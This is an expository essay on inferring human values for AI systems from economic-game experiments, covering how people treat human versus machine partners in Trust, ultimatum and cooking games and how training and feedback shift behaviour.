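In the experiment, 55 of 73 participants shared with a human and 26 of 77 shared with a machine. Solving the equation for *w* gives about 0.75 towards humans and 0.24 towards machines when *b* is 0.05. That value of *b* is arbitrary, and a better one cannot be estimated from the experiment because each participant made only one choice. The table shows how much the estimates of *w* depend on *b*.

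| *b* | Weight on a human's points | Weight on a machine's points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.23 | −0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on an assumption about noise, but the weight for humans is always above 3/7 and the weight for machines is always below it.

If people cared equally about both partners and only chose more carelessly when the partner was a machine, the formula could not produce the observed sharing rates of 75 and 34 percent. In that case *w* would stay the same and only *b* would fall, which can move the sharing rate towards one half but never past it. For any positive *b*, people share more than half the time if *w* is above 3/7 and less than half the time if it is below. The observed rates lie on opposite sides of one half, so they require different values of *w*. Chance is an unlikely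 explanation, since the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 65 to 85 percent and from 23 to 44 percent.

The formula can also describe a population in which everyone chooses consistently but people differ in how much they care, rather than one typical person who sometimes slips. The estimated *w* is then the median weight. The experiment cannot distinguish between these interpretations. Each participant faced only one kind of partner, so the change from 0.75 to 0.24 is a difference between two groups and was not observed in any one person.

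A system that had learned the weight of 0.75 from people playing with people would predict that 58 of the 77 participants would share with a machine, more than twice as many as did. If it played first in the Trust game, it would hand over the decision because it predicted an average return of 53 points. It would get about 24, less than the 30 it could have got by stopping immediately. Pooling all 150 choices wouldn't help much. The estimated weight would be 0.47, which wrongly predicts that 54 percent share with either partner.

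The single-weight model also mispredicts cooperation when every partner is human. In the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is worth 70*w* − 30 more than defecting, whatever the partner does. A weight of 0.75 therefore predicts that 75 percent of people will cooperate with another human, but only 49 percent did. Participants cooperated far more often when they expected cooperation than when they expected defection. People seem to care more about the points of a partner they expect to treat them well, and the model cannot represent that.

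### Different values or different beliefs

The lower weight for machines may reflect player two's belief that nobody receives the machine's points, rather than a change in how much they value other people's money. In the original instructions, Karpus and colleagues told participants facing a machine that their own points would become money, but did not say what would happen to the machine's. However, the test of the rules asked what both players would earn, so some participants may have assumed that the machine's points were worth something to somebody.

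If a player thinks there is a chance *q* that a person receives the machine's points, sharing is worth 70 + 70*qw*. With *w* at 0.75, a *q* of about 0.32 gives the observed rate of sharing with machines. Only the product of *q* and *w* affects the value of sharing, so a player with a weight of 0.24 who is sure a person receives the points behaves the same as a player with a weight of 0.75 who puts the chance at 0.32. Researchers could not distinguish the two by running more rounds of the same game.

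The two explanations make different predictions once players know that a particular person will receive the points.

| Explanation | Sharing when nobody mentions who gets the points | Sharing when a person gets them |
|---|---|---|
| People care less about a machine's points, whoever gets them | 34% | 34% |
| People doubt that anyone gets a machine's points | 34% | 75% |

When von Schenk and colleagues varied who received the money in other games, the result fell between these two extremes, so both explanations are probably partly true.

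Steinhardt and Evans point out that beliefs, like preferences, are never directly observed. Researchers can ask about them, and Karpus and colleagues asked participants what they expected the machine to do. But a player can be sure that a machine will cooperate without knowing who profits when it does.

The distinction matters for a system that acts on someone's behalf, such as a personal assistant program that negotiates with other people's assistants. A user who cares less about anyone represented by a machine may want the program to bargain hard. But if the user just hadn't thought about the people behind the other assistants, bargaining hard would harm people the user cares about.

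### What behaviour leaves open

An experiment that changes the beneficiary can separate these two explanations only if people more or less pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed what happens without that assumption. They imagined a system with a complete description of what a person would do in every situation. The system tries to divide this behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes.

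They proved that any reward function at all is compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable planner. For someone who shares with humans and takes everything from machines, the possible explanations include these:

- The person cares more about humans than about machines and acts accordingly.
- The person cares equally about whoever is behind either partner, but habitually forgets that machines have owners.
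- The person wants humans to lose and machines to win, but always chooses the option they like least.
- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.

The last two are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor, doesn't rule them out. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. Any complete explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. "This person wants to do exactly what they do" contains almost nothing beyond that information, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing both the person's wants and their competence adds very little length, so the third explanation is about as simple as the first.

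They also argued that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. This part is a conjecture, which they supported with examples. Americans and Indians, for example, explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, which suggests that the facts alone do not determine what counts as a mistake.

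Learning values may still be possible despite the proof. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared assumptions that nobody learned from observation alone. A designer can build in such assumptions. The Trust game is simple and participants had passed a test on its rules, so a designer can reasonably assume that they did not choose the option they liked least. That rules out the third explanation, and few people would defend the fourth. But this assumption does not settle the main question here, which is whether taking a machine's points expresses a person's values or is an oversight, and people themselves disagree about whether exploiting a machine is wrong.

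Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated what can happen when a system serves people's weaknesses instead of their values. In the simulation, a video service chose one of 1,000 videos a day for each user. Some features of a video matched what the user enjoyed, and others, such as cliffhangers, only made the user keep watching. When the service had full information about its users and chose videos to maximise completed views, users finished 77 percent of them. Their average score was −2.4, where 0 meant they were as well off as if they had done something else. When the service chose the videos users would enjoy most, they finished only 46 percent, but their average score was about +3.

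The researchers decided in advance which features counted as weaknesses, so the simulation shows the harm of confusing weaknesses with values but not how to tell them apart. Steinhardt and Evans make a similar point with a smoker named Bob, who would go on smoking in almost any circumstances. A system could predict this perfectly and still wrongly infer that he values smoking. They mention relying on choices people make after careful reflection, but say it is still difficult to turn this into a workable method. Researchers could tell participants in the Trust game who might benefit from a machine's earnings, then ask them to reconsider. Their second choices might reflect their values better than their first.

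### AI partners trained on people playing with people

Two experiments with versions of the video game Overcooked show how these problems arise in practice. In the game, cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve as many soups as they can before time runs out.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to build AI partners that work well with people. They recorded pairs of people playing a cooking game, about 16 games in each of five kitchens, and trained a program to imitate the players. They then trained an AI partner to earn as much as possible alongside this program. For comparison, they trained other AI partners only with copies of themselves or with a small group of other AIs. In one kitchen, the AI trained with copies of itself used only one of the two pots, and would wait there for a soup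 while the person filled the other.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played with one type of AI in all five kitchens. The partner trained with the human imitator did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The imitator also predicted fairly well what people did with their AI partners, and much better than a model in which people play like an AI. Records of people playing with people therefore helped predict how people would play with a machine.

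However, both players in this game receive the same reward, 20 points for every soup, so neither can gain at the other's expense. A player who gives the partner's points a weight of *w* values a soup at 20 + 20*w*, so anyone who isn't spiteful wants as many soups as possible. The successful transfer shows that people move around a kitchen in similar ways with humans and with machines, but it doesn't show whether they would be equally generous to both.

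Participants knew that their partner was an AI, and in many games some of them were "extremely non-cooperative", watching the AI or getting in its way instead of cooking. Carroll and colleagues guessed that these people were testing the AI's limits, and left their uncooperative games out of the main results. They report removing 41 of at most 300 games, though the 41 may include some with broken recordings. When the uncooperative games were included, the partner trained on human play was still clearly better than the one trained with a group of AIs, but its advantage over the one trained with copies of itself was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

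The researchers had also removed very low-scoring games from the recordings of people playing together, so the results don't show whether people were uncooperative more often with machines or with each other. They do show how a system can overestimate how cooperative people are, since uncooperative behaviour is easy to mistake for bad data.

### Altruism inferred from an online kitchen

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the game in which each cook had a separate score and the cook on the right had to walk much further for onions. The cook on the left could help by placing an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two kitchens, but lost time by doing so. The 300 participants all lived in the United States, and 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. In the first round, Latino participants passed 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered,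 compared with 0.14 for White participants.

The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function for each group. Each function took 18 numbers describing the state of the game, such as the cook's position and whether the other cook was holding an onion. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other cook holding an onion was worth 0.27 to the Latino group and 0.08 to the White group.

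Gender may explain part of that difference. Women made up 78 percent of the White group but only 52 percent of the Latino group. In an earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), men helped more than women, and this difference was twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. The cultural difference remained after the researchers controlled for gender, but they did not separate men from women when they trained the reward functions.

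Participants did not know that the other cook was a bot. Most may have assumed it was a person, although its requests for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed could have made some suspicious. The researchers did not measure what participants believed about their partner, which they list as a limitation. The learned values therefore reflect how people treated a partner that many of them probably took for human.

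Oliveira and colleagues then applied the values to a different problem, in which an AI repeatedly decides whether to keep its money or donate a unit to a poorer agent. They relabelled "other agent has onion" by hand as "other agent has the resource". The AI that learned from Latino participants donated more often than the one that learned from White participants. No people played the donation game, so it is unknown whether the two groups would differ in this way. The researchers suggest testing it.

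None of the 18 numbers recorded whether the other cook was a person or a machine, so the learned reward function gives the same value to any "other agent". If participants helped because they thought the other cook was a person, an AI that used these values to predict how people treat partners they know are machines would probably overestimate how much people help.

The values may not be very stable between humans either. Participants who received help from the bot in the second round passed about twice as many onions in the third as they had in the first, so a reward function learned from the first round no longer fit their behaviour by the third. The stakes were also unusual, because everyone received the same two dollars however many soups they delivered. If the value of 0.27 applied to the 2021 Trust game, with *b* at 0.05, about 36 percent of people would share with a human, less than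 half the observed rate. The comparison is rough because player two in the Trust game has just benefited from the partner's cooperation.

### Allowing for the partner

The records a system should learn from depend on its purpose. A system that infers how its user would want other people treated should learn from the user's dealings with people. If it learned from dealings with machines, it might adopt the weight of 0.24 and give too little to people the user would have treated well. To predict how people will treat a machine, a system should learn from records of people who knew they were dealing with one.

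The records should also show what the person believed about the partner, not just what the partner was. A log of the 2025 cooking game would correctly list every partner as a bot, but it would mislead a system learning how people treat machines. In a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people cooperated less when told that the same partner was a bot, which suggests that what people believe about a partner can matter more than what it is. It would also help to record who received the partner's earnings and whether the person knew.

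A designer without such records might learn a weight from dealings between people and then reduce it for machines, but a reduction measured in one country can fail in another. In the worked example, the American weight for machines is about 32 percent of the weight for humans. Among the Japanese participants whom Karpus and colleagues studied in 2025, 66 percent of those in the second role of the Trust game shared with a human, which corresponds to a weight of 0.62. Reducing that weight to 32 percent of its value predicts that 31 percent would share with a machine, but 56 percent did.

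## People who know they are training an AI, and systems that learn from their own encounters

Training an AI system on its own encounters with people could correct any false expectations it formed from records of people dealing with one another, but it brings two problems. People who know that a system is learning from them may change their behaviour to teach it something. A system that keeps learning from its encounters may also respond to exploitation by cooperating less, even where cooperation would leave people better off.

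In 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to be racist, and Microsoft had to shut the account down within 16 hours. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, took this as a sign that people behave differently when they can train an AI, and tested the idea in the ultimatum game.

### Turning down money to teach a machine

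In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online played 24 rounds as the responder. In each round, either another participant or an AI proposed a split of $10 that gave the responder between $1 and $6. About half had read that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a second session. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them in every round. The other half read nothing about training.

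A second experiment, with about 335 people, added a group who were told that only other participants would face the AI they trained. The table shows the differences in standard deviations, estimated from the published test statistics. A positive number means people training an AI rejected more offers than people who were not.

| Experiment | Who would face the AI | Unfair offers ($1 to $3) | Fair offers ($4 to $6) |
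|---|---|---|---|
| First | The participant | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| Second | The participant | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Second | Other participants | 0.69 | 0.29 |

All the differences except the −0.08 are statistically significant. The increase for fair offers in the second experiment came mostly from four-dollar offers.

Taken alone, the first experiment could be explained by self-interest. Participants received 5 percent of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so if each amount came up equally often, rejecting all 12 unfair offers cost about five cents on average. In the second session the rate rose to 15 percent, so a five-dollar offer was worth 45 cents more than a two-dollar offer. Participants who expected the AI to learn from rejections could have seen them as a small investment in better offers later.

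The second experiment makes this explanation unlikely, because people rejected unfair offers about equally often whether they or others would face the AI. They were willing to give up money to teach the AI fairness even when they would not benefit, but the amounts were very small. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might stop doing this if more money were at stake, since people generally accept unfair offers more often when the sums are larger.

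Responders also treated offers from the AI and from other participants alike, although Sanfey and colleagues had found in 2003 that people rejected fewer unfair offers from a computer than from a person. The researchers in the newer study suggest that participants may have felt little toward anonymous partners shown only as a simple icon, or that people may take online games less seriously than laboratory games.

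### Teaching, or just refusing

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. People again rejected more unfair offers when training an AI, whether or not they could benefit. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

The webcam icon may have made people feel watched, which often makes people behave better. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that people still gave up money to make the AI fairer after the researchers removed the icon. This weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because people who know that an AI is learning from their every choice can still feel watched.

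TRIADS, the university institute that funded the project, describes another version in which participants read that nobody in the study would face the AI after they had trained it. The results were very similar. This is some evidence against the idea that people wanted to help others, since there was apparently nobody to help. Participants may have assumed that somebody outside the study would use the AI, or the mention of training may have made them think about how they ought to behave.

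The researchers had not asked participants about their motives. Kool told WashU that participants might just have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers and "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool had people train an AI that would respond to offers. In a later session, the participants themselves or other people would make proposals to it. To earn as much as possible, participants who expected to make these proposals should have accepted every offer during training, which would have paid them immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers instead. The researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI.

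The result is good evidence against calculated self-interest but weaker evidence against deliberation. Someone who thought carefully and decided that an AI should not accept unfair offers would reject them too.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) found a more selfish pattern in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*. They used participants' choices in dictator games to train an algorithm that made decisions affecting later participants. People who knew this chose equal splits more often, but only if the algorithm's decisions might also harm them. The different games may explain the conflict with the ultimatum results. Generosity in the dictator game only costs the giver money, whereas rejecting an unfair offer also punishes the person who made it, and many people seem willing to pay for that even when no AI is learning.

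### After the training ends

Some participants in the 2024 studies came back two or three days later and played again. The researchers told them they were no longer training an AI, but those who had trained one earlier still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not. Treiman and colleagues describe the new behaviour as a habit.

"Habit" is a strong word for the effect of a session of about five minutes. People may have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent, or may not have fully believed that the training was over. Whatever the reason, a company that switched off data collection for a few days could not count on seeing its users behave normally during that time.

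The effect also depends on whether people read about the training. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, note that privacy rules increasingly require organisations to tell people about AI training and get their consent. When participants were given a choice, most agreed to take part in training but did not read the information about it. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, people spent about as long reading a detailed notice as a brief one, and their behaviour changed by about the same amount.

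People who choose to read such a notice may already care more about fairness, so part of the difference could have existed before they read it. Either way, the designer's data mix two groups who behave differently, and the designer cannot tell from a record of consent which group a person belongs to.

### Fairness from people who exploit machines

The same person could turn down two dollars from an AI to teach it fairness, then take all the points from a machine that had trusted them in the Trust game. These choices are compatible because rejecting a low offer is a refusal to be exploited, not an act of generosity.

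The machine's role also differs. In the Trust game it is a partner whose points are at stake, whereas in the training studies the AI that matters is the one being trained, which will later treat others as people have taught it to. Someone who cares very little about how much machines earn can still care a good deal about how they behave.

The researchers tested only the ultimatum game and warn that the effect may not carry over to other games, so it is unclear how training an AI would affect player two in the Trust game. People who knew that an AI would learn that role from them might share more often, to set a good example. The records would then overstate how often people share with machines they are not training.

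Even within the ultimatum game, a system that doesn't account for the motive to teach will misjudge people's values. In the model of guilt and envy described earlier, an offer of *x* dollars out of ten is worth *x* − *a*(10 − 2*x*), where *a* is the weight a person puts on getting less than the other player. If *a* is 0.5, an offer of three dollars is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the person would normally accept it. But they will reject it if they think teaching the AI a lesson is worth more than 1. A system that doesn't account for this motive will infer that *a* is above 0.75, because only then would the offer itself be worth less than zero.

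Rejecting four dollars would require an *a* above 2, which means giving up more than two dollars for each dollar by which the gap shrinks. A system that used such a weight to negotiate for this person would turn down deals the person would gladly have taken.

However, behaviour during training isn't necessarily worse evidence of what people value. Someone who rejects an unfair offer in order to teach an AI may be expressing a view about how machines should treat people, which some designers want to know. But the rejection is a poor guide to what the same person will accept when they aren't training an AI. Treiman gave GovTech the example of people who drive extra carefully because they are training a self-driving car. The car would learn to drive perfectly, which could be dangerous in a city like St. Louis, where other drivers often run yellow lights.

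### When trusting people stops paying

Feedback is a problem even if people behave naturally. In the 2021 Trust game, a selfish player one earns more on average by trusting when the share of partners who cooperate, *c*, is above 3/7 (about 43 percent), because the expected 70*c* points then exceed the 30 points for stopping. The table applies this threshold to the rates that Karpus and colleagues compared in 2025.

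| Player two | Share who cooperate | Average points from trusting | Gain or loss compared with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, with a human | 75% | 52.7 | +22.7 |
| Americans, with a machine | 34% | 23.6 | −6.4 |
| Japanese, with a human | 66% | about 46 | +16 |
| Japanese, with a machine | 56% | about 39 | +9 |

A system trained on games between Americans would start by trusting people. If its designers then retrained it on its own games, with earning points as its only goal, it would learn to stop trusting people if the other players were American, but to keep trusting them if the games were played in Japan.

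How quickly this happens depends on how the system combines old and new data. If it began with the 73 American choices towards humans and added its own games one at a time, with 34 percent of partners sharing, its estimate would fall below 43 percent after about 260 games. A system that gave more weight to recent games would reach that point much sooner.

Once the system stopped trusting people, it would also stop learning about them, because player two makes a choice only if player one hands over the decision. It would never find out that people had become more cooperative, or that it had given up too early. If a system in Japan played five games and continued only if at least three partners shared, it would give up about 39 percent of the time at the true sharing rate of 56 percent, even though trusting earns more there. It could catch the mistake by occasionally trusting someone anyway,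 but in the American case it would lose about six points each time.

When the system stops trusting Americans, it gains 6 points a game, but player two loses about 60, falling from an average of about 90 points to 30. The third of people who would have shared lose 40 points each because others did not share.

Karpus and colleagues warned of this development in 2021. They wrote that if machines became less cooperative in this way, the fault "would not be in our algorithms but in ourselves".

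People may in turn adapt to the retrained system. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) studies a similar process in areas such as credit scoring, where applicants change their behaviour to get a better score and lenders retrain their algorithms in response. It criticises earlier models for treating this as a single exchange when it usually continues for many rounds. A machine that stopped trusting people might lead them to treat machines less considerately, although the Trust game experiments did not test this.

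The decline is not inevitable, even for a selfish system. Blonski and colleagues trained an algorithm to maximise its earnings, and it learned to start by cooperating when another round was likely. Player one in the Trust game has no such reason to cooperate, because the partners never meet again.

### A system with a different goal

A system built to serve people doesn't have to respond like a selfish player, because it can count player two's points as well. Suppose it gives those points a weight of *W*, compared with 1 for its own. Trusting is then worth 70*c* + *W*(100 − 30*c*) and stopping is worth 30 + 30*W*. Trusting is better when

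*c* > (30 − 70*W*) / (70 − 30*W*).

| Weight on the person's points (*W*) | Cooperation rate above which the system should trust |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 15% |
| 3/7 | 0% |

If people cooperate with machines at the American rate, a weight of 0.11 on their points is enough for the system to go on trusting them. With a weight above 3/7, it should trust them even if everyone takes all the points. It can still learn from its encounters that most people won't share, and predict its earnings correctly, without giving their points less weight.

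This is harder to justify when the system acts for a particular person, who loses six points a game when the system trusts. An assistant that gives its user's money to strangers serves the user only if the user wants that, so the weight should reflect how much the user cares about strangers. The estimates of *w* from Americans sharing with humans were all above 3/7, which suggests that many users would want their assistant to keep trusting. But those estimates come from people whose partner had just trusted them, and users may feel less generous towards strangers who have done nothing for them yet.

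### What designers can do

The least intrusive option is to keep better records. Besides what people believed about their partner and its earnings, a designer can record whether they knew they were training it and whether they had recently trained an AI, since the effect of training can last for days. Treiman and colleagues recommend documenting such shifts in behaviour. Designers can then analyse different groups separately without making the system treat anyone differently.

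But collecting this information can affect what people do. Asking people mid-conversation whether they think they are talking to a machine could make them suspicious, so it is better to ask afterwards. Designers could also wait until afterwards to ask for permission to use the data, though this would work best the first time, because people would then expect the question. Even with perfect records, designers could not tell how people in one group would have behaved in another, because those who read notices or agree to training may differ from those who don't.

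Records of people's beliefs and reasons can help explain their behaviour, as they did in the 2021 experiments. A system cannot distinguish exploitation from mistrust using choices alone. But people may report beliefs that suit them, as von Schenk and colleagues suspected of players who said that nobody received a machine's money. People may also not know their own reasons if they reject unfair offers by intuition, as the 2025 training studies suggest.

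Instead of learning how cooperative to be, a system could follow a fixed rule. This would make it predictable and protect it from the downward spiral, because being exploited would not change its behaviour. However, people who know that a system always cooperates may exploit it more readily. Always trusting also loses the system's user money where few people share, while never trusting misses the gains from dealing with people who would share.

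A compromise is to fix the weight *W* and let the system learn the cooperation rate *c*. With a weight of 0.2, the system would keep trusting people at the American cooperation rate of 34 percent but stop if the rate fell below 25 percent. People as a group would have some reason to limit how much they exploit it, although no single person's choice would make much difference. The designer would still have to choose the weight, which cannot be determined from how people play the game.

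Conditional cooperation, in which the system cooperates only with people who cooperate, gives each person a reason to do so. In the 2026 experiment with GPT-5.2, people cooperated at high rates with a partner that retaliated and could talk. But the system has to meet the same people again and recognise them. Systems that meet strangers could share records of how people behaved elsewhere, but this would considerably reduce privacy, and people might find it hard to recover from one mistake on their record. The fair agents in the Chinese experiment did fairly well in single encounters with strangers, though people often broke their word to them.

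Incentives can also change how people treat one another in unexpected ways. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models a population that plays the ultimatum game and gradually copies the strategies that earn the most. Without information about one another's past choices, the simulated people end up making and accepting very low offers. The model then adds a minority of artificial agents that are more likely to accept generous offers. These agents also try to offer each person the least that person will accept, so people who demand more get more.

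Depending on where the population starts, everyone may become fairer, nothing may improve, or people may deal fairly with the artificial agents while rejecting offers from one another. The last outcome disappears if the agents' minimum acceptable offer is an equal split instead of a quarter. The model contains no real people, but it shows that a system can succeed in its own encounters and still make dealings between people worse.

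People also need to understand a conditional rule for it to work as intended. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports user studies that support the idea that people misjudge how heavily an algorithm weighs different factors, and so put too much effort into some and too little into others. This could help or hurt the organisation using the algorithm. Such misjudgment is a reason to use simple, openly stated rules, such as cooperating for as long as the other side does.

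Finally, a designer could hide that the system is a machine. The 2019 bot experiment and the results of Dvorak and colleagues suggest that people would probably cooperate more. But this would deceive them, and the resulting records would be a poor guide to how people treat a system they know is a machine. The system's predictions could fail as soon as people found out.

Karpus and colleagues point out that the long-term effects of disguising machines are also unknown. Deception may not be necessary, since artificial agents achieved the best possible outcomes without it in many of the cases that Cimpeanu and Stewart modelled. But in a repeated game where players can give up some of their own payoff to help each other, the agents tended to encourage cooperation more easily when they hid their identity.
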